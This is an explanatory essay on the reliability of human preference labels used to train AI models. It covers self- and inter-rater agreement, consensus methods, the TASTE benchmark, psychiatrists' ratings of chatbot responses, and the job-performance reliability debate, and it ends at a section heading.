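Workers disagreed with each other on 33.3% of the labels and with themselves on 25.8%. Subtracting the second rate from the first, the same method that separates taste from momentary error in scores, attributes roughly three-quarters of the disagreement between people to instability and only a quarter to lasting differences between them. This counts against the assumption that disagreement mostly reflects personal perspectives.

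Abercrombie and colleagues also proposed a way to diagnose individual items. If raters are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other, the item is probably subjective. If they are inconsistent with themselves and also disagree with each other, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. In the first test of this proposal, two researchers sorted items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories did not explain the agreement rates. Agreement between the two researchers was also low, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 across the four tasks.

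### Looking for consistency without repeats

Repeated judgments cost money, and most datasets have none. One substitute is to check whether a rater differs from the others in the same way on different items. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) did this with reactions to imagined emotional situations. Participants answered 17 questions about each situation, including how pleasant it was and how responsible they felt for it. Quality checks left 41 participants, each of whom had rated up to 30 situations. The average of about four ratings per situation had a reliability of 0.441, which by the Spearman–Brown formula implies about 0.18 for a single rater.

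To see whether the disagreement was only noise, the researchers compared each person's answers about a situation with the average answers of the others who rated it. This gave a profile of 17 differences. They split the person's situations into two random halves, averaged the profiles within each half and correlated the two averages. The correlation was 0.659, compared with −0.016 when they shuffled the raters' identities. Removing each person's habit of giving high, low or widely spread scores did not reduce the 0.659 correlation. Someone who felt unusually responsible in one set of situations therefore tended to feel the same way in the other.

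For preference labels, the equivalent would be to check whether Vera sides with the warmer output more often than other raters do in both halves of her pairs. A high correlation would not mean that any one label reveals much about her. The 0.659 is a correlation between averages over about 15 situations each, and the correlation for single situations, estimated with the Spearman–Brown formula, is only about 0.11. The check also misses opinions about one item alone, such as a dislike of a particular phrase, which showing her the same pair again would catch. It also can't separate a taste from a private reading of the question, because a person who takes "effort" to mean physical effort will also differ consistently from the others.

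Another substitute needs three outputs for the same prompt. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C ought to prefer A to C, which makes the three choices transitive. If the rater picks C over A instead, the choices form a cycle and cannot all come from one ranking. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposed measuring consistency by the share of triples that are transitive, partly because repeating a task may also measure tiredness and carelessness.

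This share needs a correction for chance. With ties allowed, three comparisons have 27 possible outcomes, of which 13 are transitive, so random answers pass 48% of the time. Without ties, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so random answers pass 75% of the time. A pass rate of 90% therefore gives a kappa of 0.81 with ties but 0.60 without them. Amidei considers the check unsuitable for forced choices, which rules it out for many preference datasets.

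The check also assumes that the rater applies one criterion throughout. Given a third condolence note, C, a rater might prefer A to B for its tact, B to C for its warmth and C to A for its brevity, with a sound reason each time. This is more likely when raters are told to judge overall quality. Raters in the image study had a related difficulty comparing images. One image might make a disabled person look childlike while another left out the disability, and the raters could not say consistently which was worse. The researchers therefore asked for a separate score for each image.

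A rater's choices can also be perfectly transitive without being stable over time. If Una is in a sentimental mood all afternoon, she may rank every set of notes by warmth without any cycles, then rank them differently the next day.

### Answers with no preference behind them

A stable preference can be the target only if the rater has one. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often lack one, especially on questions of value. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people who were asked the same political questions months apart answered almost at random. Such people may have no opinion and answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes.

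Ghafouri and colleagues also draw on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. This would explain why someone may choose A over B but give B the higher score when asked to rate each separately.

A constructed preference still carries information. If Una would choose the warmer note in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues would call this a weak preference and accept that a developer may reasonably train on it. The target is then her probability of choosing B, $p_h(x)$, rather than a single correct choice. A non-attitude has no underlying preference to measure, so more repeats would only estimate the odds of a random choice more precisely.

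Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unstable judgments can depend on the wording of a prompt or the order of the outputs, and that a reward model may learn these patterns as if they were values. This is their answer to the objection that random judgments do little harm because they average out over a large dataset.

Their most direct evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

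They based this partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. That largely explains why they found that all the inconsistent scores for greetings and similar exchanges were non-attitudes. They also examined only cases with large gaps, so these 44 cases cannot show how often raters have no preference.

The paper's broader count for PRISM is less convincing. It includes 136 inconsistent pairs of scores, but the researchers matched the pairs by prompt, and the responses were identical in only 65 of them. A rater who gives very different scores to two different answers to the same question may be judging them well. In a larger set of pairs, the rate of inconsistency stayed at 54% to 55% as the researchers raised the required similarity between prompts from 0.60 to 1.00. They present this as a sign of robustness, but the rate should have fallen if it mainly measured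 unstable judgment.

*PluriHarms* has no repeated prompts, so the researchers compared each rater's scores on prompts that they considered equivalent. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, the average over all raters was also higher for the first wording, at 79.6 against 64.7, so the raters as a group did not treat the two prompts as equivalent. A pair of questions about finding flaws in software is better evidence of instability, because the averages were nearly equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of the raters changed their score by more than 30 points.

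### Does variation across prompts measure instability?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters in *PluriHarms* flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the mean rating by over 13 points out of 100. The more consistent raters were stricter. If the inconsistent raters had no real preferences, their answers would be making the labels more lenient.

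The 13-point figure overstates the effect of filtering because it is the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average only about half as far, some 6.6 points. The flips come from simulated panels of five raters. The majority changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half, but also for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Some of the flips may therefore come from restricting the panel to any subgroup.

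A more serious problem is that the measure of inconsistency involves no repeated judgments. The researchers sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores for different prompts on the theme}}{\text{expected variance for random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

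They read a ratio well below 1 as a sign of a settled view and a ratio near 1 as a sign of a weak or missing one. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose one rater scores all five prompts on a theme 90, while another scores the three worst 90 and the two mildest 30. The second rater has a higher variance and a lower average (66 against 90), even if each rater would repeat their own scores exactly next month. In terms of the random-effects model, the numerator includes the item effect and the rater's stable taste as well as momentary error, but only momentary error is instability.

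The paper's own comparison of similar prompts illustrates the conflict. The researchers expect raters to see more harm in a request for pupils' personal details than in a question about how a school records grades, and they count a rater who scores the first as much more harmful as consistent. But if both prompts fall under the same theme, those scores increase the rater's inconsistency ratio.

The link between inconsistency and leniency may therefore mean only that people who distinguish mild prompts from serious ones give lower scores, on average, than people who condemn them all. In that case, filtering by this ratio would remove careful raters. The result is good evidence that the choice of raters affects the verdict, but only repeated ratings of the same prompts could establish that the excluded raters lacked preferences.

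Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that future projects repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Even with 20 repeats, the estimate for a rater who truly makes the same choice 75% of the time would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. That many repeats may be enough to flag a rater who answers at random, but not to rank the others.

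### What a consistent label can still get wrong

Raters who remember their first answers look more consistent than they are, and a longer interval between ratings makes them less likely to remember. Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed 56 language-processing papers that reported intrarater agreement, and both of the papers that tested different intervals found that consistency fell as the interval grew. But a longer interval also gives people time to change their minds, as the image rater may have done over six months. An intrarater figure is therefore hard to interpret without the interval, and 15 of the 56 papers gave too little detail to work it out.

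Having a rater repeat a comparison also doesn't remove a stable bias, because someone who always picks the longer answer will do so again. Qiu and colleagues swapped the two outputs on the repeat, which can expose a habit of favouring one side of the screen but not a habit of favouring length.

A rater's habit of favoring longer answers is part of their preference if the developer defines preference as what the rater would choose again under the same conditions, but it may be an error if the developer means what the rater would choose after reading both answers carefully. The image rater who overlooked a blindfold might have given the same high score the next day, and both scores would have been wrong by that rater's own later standard.

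This target is more clearly limited on questions of fact, where the rater can be wrong. If Vera mistakenly believes that antibiotics cure colds, she will always prefer an answer that recommends them. Her labels would record her preference perfectly, but a model trained on them could give bad medical advice.

Abercrombie and colleagues found the largest gap between raters' agreement with themselves (72.6%) and with others (58.6%) when raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. The gap was smaller for offensiveness and sentiment, where personal opinion might seem to matter more. When a question has a right answer, a lasting disagreement means that at least one rater is consistently wrong, and asking both again will not reveal which.

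## Rater consensus as the target

When repeating a question can't settle a disagreement, developers usually ask several people and treat their consensus label as the target. Methods for producing that label rest on different assumptions about why raters differ.

### How often labellers agree

In the early preference datasets, labellers agreed on roughly 60% to 77% of comparisons. OpenAI reported in 2020 that its own researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons between summaries. Its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported 72.6% agreement among the labellers whose choices trained the model and 77.3% among a separate group who only helped evaluate it. That year, Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found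 that most of the major RLHF papers give no agreement statistic.

More recent agreement rates are no higher. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course relabel 720 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, with two people labeling each comparison. They asked annotators to choose the response of better "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined. The two annotators gave the same answer 59% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.40.

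The 59% is lower than OpenAI's 73% partly because annotators could also answer that they had no preference. The published figures imply that when both annotators stated a preference, they agreed about 72% of the time.

Agreement can be much lower on specialized material. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers who compared research proposals agreed with each other only 53% of the time. *TASTE* also tested ways to raise that rate.

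### Votes and averages

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a vote improves on one person's judgment. If one option is right and each voter independently picks it 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters and 84% with five.

This calculation assumes that raters disagree because each makes occasional mistakes, at the same rate and independently of the others. If all five raters tend to pick the longer answer regardless of quality, they will often make the same mistake, and the extra votes will add little.

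Averaging also accounts for how strongly each rater prefers an output. Suppose the scale runs from −2 for "A much better" to +2 for "B much better". Ruth, Sam and Tom each score the condolence notes −1, while Una and Vera each score them +2. The majority prefers A, but the average is +0.2, which favors B.

Averaging assumes that raters use the scale the same way and that their errors cancel out. If Vera marks all her preferences as strong and Ruth marks all hers as slight, Vera has twice as much influence on the result, even if they feel equally strongly.

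### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

Some raters are more careful or better informed than others, so a developer may want to give their votes more weight. But measuring a rater's accuracy seems to require the right answers, which are what the developer is trying to find. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the raters' accuracy and the right answers together. In their example, a group of anaesthetists had judged whether the same patients were fit for a general anaesthetic.

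For preference labels, the procedure goes as follows:

1. For each pair, take the share of raters who chose A as a first estimate of the probability that A is the better output.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing all of that rater's choices with these probabilities.
3. Recalculate the probability for each pair, giving more weight to the raters who now seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

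Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. Let $p_j$ be the estimated accuracy of rater $j$. If A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes, and the raters' errors are independent, the odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{P(\text{A is better})}{P(\text{B is better})} = \prod_{j \text{ chose A}} \frac{p_j}{1-p_j} \; \prod_{j \text{ chose B}} \frac{1-p_j}{p_j}$$

The full method estimates a separate error rate for each possible correct answer, so it can also handle a rater who makes more mistakes when B is better than when A is better.

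Suppose the procedure estimates, over many pairs, that Ruth, Sam and Tom are each 80% accurate, Una is 60% accurate and Vera is 40% accurate. In their second round of votes on the condolence notes, the first three chose A and the other two chose B. Each vote for A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 4, for a total of 64. Una's vote for B multiplies them by 2/3. Vera's vote for B multiplies them by 3/2, because a vote from someone who is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite answer. The final odds are 64 to 1, or a 98% probability that A is better, although only three of the five raters chose it.

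This is a sensible use of Vera's vote if the question has a right answer and she often misses it. But in this example Vera simply likes warmer notes, and 55% of the judgments from all users would favour B. The procedure therefore assigns near certainty to an answer that most users would reject. It assumes that each pair has one correct answer and that raters differ only in how well they find it, so it has to treat unusual taste as incompetence.

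The procedure uses no correct answers from outside the data, so the raters who agree most with the others will usually get the highest estimated accuracy. If three of five raters share a bias toward long answers, the procedure may well estimate that they are the most accurate and give less weight to the two who read more carefully.

### Adjudication and discussion

In expert adjudication, a specialist decides the items that the raters dispute. This assumes that raters disagree because some lack knowledge the specialist has. *Modernizing Ground Truth* describes a project in which AI models had disagreed on difficult cases, and two experts reviewed those cases separately and then agreed on an answer. The resulting labels were more reliable than the originals.

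Adjudication works well for questions with a settled answer, such as whether antibiotics cure colds, but less well when specialists disagree. Jafari and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts often failed to settle disputes between crowdworkers and introduced new ones.

Raters can also discuss their answers and then revise them. Discussion helps if they disagree because someone misread the item or overlooked something. But they may also come to agree for worse reasons, such as deferring to the more confident speaker.

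*Modernizing Ground Truth* criticizes studies that report only that the raters discussed their disagreements until kappa reached a set level, such as 0.80. Forcing raters to agree deletes real ambiguity from the data when both readings are defensible, as may happen when one teacher sees a tutor's hint as useful support and another sees it as giving away the answer. A high kappa after the discussion also proves little, because the raters have heard each other's answers. A more informative check is whether people who took no part in the discussion agree with the outcome.

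### Discussion and revision in TASTE

Baig and colleagues made this check. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 prompts, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers read each set of three proposals, scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, then each revised their own scores.

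The partners did not have to agree. In one discussion, a researcher defended a proposal as a simple first step, while their partner thought it lacked novelty. They heard each other out and left their rankings essentially unchanged.

Baig and colleagues tested a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same prompt by comparing it with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had read the same proposals but had not heard the discussion. The table gives the rate of agreement with the other pair.

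| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All labels | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report an improvement from 53% to 68%, but this combines the effect of discussion with that of keeping only the labels given with strong confidence. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement over all labels fell slightly. Averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the 68% does not come merely from combining two opinions.

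The 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, and chance could easily explain its nine-point lead over the strong-confidence labels from before the discussion. The difference was larger for proposals written for different prompts. When a researcher was strongly confident and scored two such proposals at least two points apart, agreement was 59% before discussion and 79% after it. But these comparisons reuse the same few proposals, so they provide less information than the same number of independent comparisons would.

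Discussion may have improved the researchers' confidence ratings more than their preferences. A researcher who can answer a colleague's objections to their favourite proposal has better reason to be confident in it, and one who cannot may lower their confidence without changing their scores.

The transcripts suggest why discussion did not bring the researchers closer overall. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to classify 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A short conversation can clear up such problems. But in 23% of the disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about the evidence, such as how well a technique would generalize, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. Ten more minutes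 of discussion would probably not have settled many of these disagreements.

### What the final TASTE labels measure

The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, a model must predict which proposal one researcher, called the anchor rater, preferred. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if the anchor rater was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances.

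The labels are therefore individual preferences, selected because they seemed likely to match a consensus, but without requiring other people to agree. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92, and the top two supplied 65. The outsiders' majority agreed with the anchor rater on 63 pairs and disagreed on 16, so a model that predicted that majority perfectly would be marked wrong on those 16. The outsiders were evenly split on 6 pairs, and the other 7 gave no usable comparison.

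Baig and colleagues put human agreement with the labels at 77%, and also give a figure of 83% in a blog post about the benchmark. The figures differ because 74 of the 92 pairs combine proposals from different prompts, and often no outsider had scored both. To get the 77%, the researchers randomly drew one outsider's score for each proposal and counted the higher-scoring proposal as preferred. The 83% covers only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

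Leniency becomes a problem again when different people score the two outputs, because it cancels out only when one person judges both. If a strict researcher gives the better proposal a 2 and a generous one gives the worse proposal a 3, the comparison comes out backwards even if both would have preferred the same proposal. Baig and colleagues therefore believe that 77% is slightly too low. But the 83% comes from a different set of pairs, which may be easier, so leniency may not explain the whole gap.

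Both figures are imprecise. The estimate ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the researchers dropped to meet the limit of ten appearances. It was about 70% on the 52 pairs that included none of the four most common proposals.

The filters also change the question. The original question was which of two proposals experienced researchers prefer, and agreement on it was close to chance. The benchmark includes only pairs where the researcher was sure of their preference and saw a large difference. Only 18 of the 135 possible pairs within a prompt passed the filters. The 77% is a fair measure of human agreement on these clear cases, but it is weak evidence of how far people would agree on similar proposals, which a research manager might often have to choose between.

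There are good reasons to use a filter of this kind. *Modernizing Ground Truth* points out that when raters from different backgrounds agree about something hard to judge, the item is probably an unusually clear example, and clear examples are useful even if they are rare. Baig and colleagues selected pairs by the anchor rater's own confidence and scores, not by whether outsiders agreed, so the selection did not guarantee the improvement. However, they checked that their criteria raised agreement on the same data they used to build the benchmark, so the final figure may be somewhat optimistic.

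Dsouza and Kovatchev used a more circular filter. They dropped the 13% of comparisons on which their two annotators differed most, which was bound to raise agreement, and kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64. The filter would still be useful if the dropped comparisons were inherently ambiguous, but most of them probably were not. When the same annotators scored each response separately, the largest disagreements were mostly on different items. The filtered dataset would therefore depend on which format the researchers used.

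The best of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the TASTE labels. Some readers called the comparison with the human figure unfair because the researchers had discussed the proposals before settling on their scores and the models had not. The models did get more time to think, and Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, but it was the only model to improve in both formats tested.

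The objection seems right, since more reasoning is still not the same as hearing a colleague's criticisms. Both the anchor raters and the outsiders had discussed the proposals with a partner. When Baig and colleagues applied the same confidence and score filters to the researchers' original scores, agreement on pairs from different prompts was 59%. Fable 5 scored about the same, though on a different set of pairs. The results support the narrower conclusion that models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals.

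The models in the study released after Fable 5 did no better. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched 51% of the labels and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched 48%. On 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little. A low score means only that a model's choices differ from those of a handful of researchers, mainly two.

### Experts with different standards

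The disagreements in TASTE were partly about what future experiments would find, so evidence could in principle settle some of them. Jafari and colleagues studied three psychiatrists who disagreed about what an AI system ought to do.

The three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including potential harm, empathy and whether it made the limits of an AI system clear. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and comparing practice ratings. The reliability of one psychiatrist's ratings still ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, below the 0.40 that the researchers treat as the minimum. The reliability of the three psychiatrists' average rating ranged from 0.223 to 0.556.

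In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt the user and was fairly content with a response that avoided harm. Expert B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. Expert C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI system usually can't know.

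The experts disagreed most about how responses should address the limits of AI. Expert C gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Few did, and Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy, and gave an average score of 3.8.

Jafari and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 for this factor, and take the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. But a constant difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though the two raters never ranked any responses in opposite orders. Expert C's scores hardly varied, so they show almost nothing about which responses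 Expert C thought were better.

This limits what the study implies for preference labels, where a rater's general strictness cancels out. If the psychiatrists had chosen between pairs, Expert C might have called most pairs ties on this factor, and the three might have agreed more often than the coefficients suggest. Strictness explains only part of the disagreement, because across all factors Expert A gave a higher score than Expert C in 52% of cases and a lower one in 15%.

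For a safety label, though, raters may disagree about how strict the standard should be. A developer might want to know whether a response makes the limits of AI clear enough. Expert A would usually say yes and Expert C would usually say no, so Expert B would decide the majority. Averaging the scores of A and C gives about 3, which suggests a mediocre response and matches neither expert's view. It would be more useful for the developer to learn that the experts disagree about whether a chatbot must say outright that it is an AI, and then write a rule to settle it.

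Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differing clinical frameworks. With only one psychiatrist for each framework, nobody can tell whether the disagreement is between schools of psychiatry or just between these three people. The interviews also took place after the ratings, so the psychiatrists' explanations may be neater than their reasoning was at the time. The framework explanation is most convincing for Expert C, whose stated rule would produce almost exactly the row of 2s in the data.

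The psychiatrists also disagreed more on some of the topics where a mistake could do the most harm. Their scores lay an average of 0.60 points from the mean on responses that might support suicidal thoughts or reinforce hallucinations, compared with 0.46 on responses about ADHD. A consensus label would therefore hide more disagreement on the more dangerous topics.

### Keeping the whole distribution

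Suppose 100 raters split 51 to 49 in favour of A on one pair and 95 to 5 on another. A majority vote labels both pairs A, so the labels alone don't show which pair was nearly a tie. Federico Cabitza and colleagues object to this loss of information and argue for perspectivism, the view that a dataset should preserve disagreement between annotators because it is informative. Jafari and colleagues likewise recommend training methods that learn from expert disagreement instead of averaging it away.

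The simplest way to do this is to store the share of raters who chose each output, here 0.51 and 0.95. If raters give scores instead, a developer can store how many raters gave each score. If half the raters give a response a 2 and half give it a 4, the average is the same as if everyone had given it a 3, and only the full distribution shows that the raters were split. *Modernizing Ground Truth* suggests letting an annotator attach several labels to one item and flag any they are unsure of.

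Even a full distribution of answers for each item doesn't show who gave which answer. Jafari and colleagues could trace the disagreement over the limits of AI to a consistent rule only because they knew which scores came from Expert C. With anonymous counts, they couldn't have ruled out that different people were strict on different days.

A distribution is also hard to estimate from a few raters. Three raters drawn at random from a large group will be unanimous 25% of the time if opinion in the group is split 51 to 49, and 86% of the time if it is split 95 to 5. A unanimous vote of three is therefore only modest evidence that a pair is uncontroversial, and many datasets have only one or two labels for each pair.

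The main argument for a consensus label is that decisions often need one answer. A chatbot has to send one reply, and a safety filter has to block a message or let it through. Someone who has the full distribution of ratings still needs a rule for turning it into a decision, such as majority vote.

Keeping the distribution of ratings lets the developer choose that rule later and use different rules for different purposes. For example, a filter might block a reply about suicide if at least 20% of clinicians consider it dangerous, but block a rude joke only if most raters object. If the dataset contains only majority labels, a reply that 30% of clinicians considered dangerous is recorded as safe, and the developer can't apply the stricter rule.

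## The pool of possible raters as the target

A majority label and a full distribution of ratings both describe the people who took part. If the developer had hired other raters, the same pair of outputs might have received a different label. The pooled target removes this dependence on who was hired by averaging over everyone the developer could have asked.

The argument for using the pool as the target is that a conclusion about the condolence notes shouldn't depend on who was at work the day the panel compared them. The developer wanted to learn about the notes and picked these five people only because they were available. If Vera had been ill that day and a stranger had taken her place, her taste for warmth and her slips of attention would have left the data, but whatever raters in general see in the notes would have stayed. On this view, only the part of a rating that would remain if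 the rater changed is signal. In the random-effects model, this part is the item effect, and Vera's lasting taste is as much an error as her momentary lapses.

On this view, the right measure of a label's quality is interrater reliability, which is 0.40 in the invented example. The intrarater reliability of 0.75 is too high because it counts each rater's personal taste as information about the outputs.

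A developer who relies on intrarater reliability could hire the wrong raters. Suppose one vendor's raters have the variances of the invented example, while a second vendor's raters have a shared variance of 0.50, a rater-specific variance of 0.10 and a momentary variance of 0.40. The first vendor's raters repeat their own judgments more consistently, with an intrarater reliability of 0.75 against 0.60. But the average of five ratings, each from a different rater, has a reliability of 0.77 for the first vendor and 0.83 for the second.

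The argument depends on the value judgment that the conclusion should be the same whoever does the rating. This is plausible for a chatbot that millions of people use, but not for an assistant that works only for Vera.

### The 0.52 estimate

Personnel psychologists have disputed this argument since the 1990s as it applies to supervisors' ratings of employees. They check whether an employment test works by correlating people's test scores with the ratings their supervisors later give them. Noise in the ratings lowers this correlation, so psychologists often divide the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the highest correlation a perfect test could reach. Assuming a lower reliability therefore makes the test look better.

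Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, pooled the existing studies. The interrater reliability of one supervisor's rating of overall performance was 0.52, across 40 samples with 14,650 people. The intrarater reliability, measured when the same supervisor rated the same people again, was 0.81, across 12 samples with 1,374 people. They concluded that researchers who corrected with intrarater figures got biased results.

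The choice of reliability estimate noticeably changes the corrected correlation. A table in *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings*, by Shen, Cucina and colleagues, gives an uncorrected correlation of 0.37 between tests of general mental ability and supervisors' ratings. Correcting with a reliability of 0.81 raises this to 0.41, and correcting with 0.52 raises it to 0.51.

Subtracting one reliability from the other suggests that about 52% of the variance in ratings is shared, 29% is specific to the supervisor and 19% is momentary. This split is rough because the two figures come from different samples and some employees really improve or get worse between ratings.

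The figures also don't apply to preference labels. In most of these studies, each employee has their own pair of supervisors, so a strict supervisor's low marks look the same as a low opinion of that employee. Differences in leniency therefore lower the 0.52, but they cancel out when one rater compares two outputs.

### Can a consistent opinion be an error?

Murphy and DeShon (2000) argued in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* that the correlation between two supervisors' ratings is not a measure of reliability. Supervisors often know different sides of an employee. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, give the example of one supervisor who has mostly seen an employee work with clients and another who has mostly seen the same employee manage logistics. If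 the employee is better at one than the other, the supervisors can disagree and both be right.

Supervisors also differ in their relationships with their staff and in their political motives. One may give generous marks to keep the peace, while another may give low marks to justify a dismissal. Murphy and DeShon argued that these differences are not random measurement error, because they have causes and recur from one rating to the next.

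They argued that the correlation between two supervisors' ratings can be lower or higher than the true reliability. For example, it would be too low if the supervisors accurately reported on different parts of the job, and too high if both inflated the marks of the same well-connected employees.

Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that interrater reliability is the only appropriate coefficient for correcting a test's correlation with ratings. They listed four kinds of error that it accounts for: passing moods, unsystematic slips, the supervisor's leniency, and halo, which is a general impression of an employee that colours the supervisor's judgment of everything the employee does. An intrarater coefficient would count leniency and halo as signal, because a supervisor who rates the same people again will probably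 repeat both.

Their main criticism was that Murphy and DeShon had confused reliability with validity. Reliability coefficients are not meant to show whether what supervisors agree on is related to job performance.

They also argued that Murphy and DeShon's position would make ordinary measurement theory unusable throughout psychology. On a vocabulary test, for example, someone may know a hard word only because it appeared in a novel the person read last month. The correct answer has a cause and would recur if the same word were tested again, but the test included that word partly by luck. If nothing with a cause counted as error, hardly any test score would contain error.

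In their 2000 rejoinder, *Progress in psychometrics*, Murphy and DeShon said their critics were defending ideas the field had left behind over the previous three decades. They argued that modern theory ties a measurement model closely to an account of what produces the scores. An analyst should therefore find out why supervisors differ before deciding which differences are error.

Part of this dispute comes from the word "random". Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, observe that a rater's leniency is random between individuals but systematic within them. The same is true of taste. Vera consistently prefers warmth, but if the developer assigns raters by lottery, chance determines whether someone with her taste rates the condolence notes. Schmidt and colleagues are therefore right that her taste is an error in an estimate of the pool's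 view, but Murphy and DeShon are also right that it isn't noise in any other sense and may contain information.

The defence is weaker if the developer doesn't assign raters at random. Suppose Vera rates every message about bereavement because she works the shift when they arrive. Her taste then biases all the labels on that topic in the same direction, and collecting more messages won't average out the bias. The TASTE benchmark has a similar weakness, since most of its labels come from two researchers.

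Generalizability theory estimates how much of the variance comes from the raters, but the analyst has to decide whether to treat that variance as signal or error. The theory therefore can't settle the disagreement between the two sides.

Jackson and colleagues considered counting only part of the rater variance as reliable. In two samples of 392 and 342 employees, a general effect explained more than 27% of the variance in supervisors' ratings, and rater-related effects explained more than 49%. To estimate how much of the rater variance might be reliable, they used research on assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates perform set exercises. Counting even a moderate share as reliable brought reliability much closer to accepted standards. With the rough split above, for example, counting half of the supervisor-specific variance as signal would raise the reliability from 0.52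 to about 0.67.

Nobody knows how much of the rater variance is reliable, because studies of supervisors rarely record which parts of an employee's work each supervisor has seen. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to suppose that some of it is, but not all.

### The dispute over correcting with 0.52

The argument then moved from the type of coefficient to its size. In *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014) argued that employment tests seemed to be getting better only because researchers corrected for such unreliable ratings. Earlier studies had found that tests could explain at most about 16% of the variance in job performance, but newer ones reported that a single test or other predictor explained 16% to 36%.

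Correcting for reliability can account for a jump of this size. A mental ability test with a correlation of 0.37 explains about 14% of the variance before correction and about 26% after correction with a reliability of 0.52. LeBreton and colleagues applied such corrections to several predictors at once and found that the combination explained a suspiciously large share of performance. They concluded that a reliability of 0.52 is too low to justify the correction.

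Shen and colleagues defended the original estimate of 0.52 by pointing to others that ranged from 0.45 to 0.60, including a 0.55 that they attributed to a 1990 study by Hannah Rothstein. But the data behind the 0.55 also supplied about two-thirds of the people used to calculate the 0.52, so the estimates are less independent than they look.

They also gave the clearest short argument for the pooled target. A company uses a test to benefit the organization, not any one supervisor, so the test should predict what the ratings of multiple "possible" supervisors would have in common. Averaging several supervisors' ratings of each employee tends to cancel out their individual views, and the shared part rises from 52% of the variance with one supervisor to 68% with two and 76% with three.

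Shen and colleagues replied that many of the combined predictors overlap, so each adds less than its own correlation suggests. Some, such as support from coworkers, are also unknown when a company hires someone.

They accepted that the right correction depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to explain the ratings that supervisors gave should not correct for unreliability. The correction is for someone who wants to know about the performance behind the ratings, and it estimates how well a test would predict a hypothetical, perfectly reliable rating.

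### One dataset with three answers

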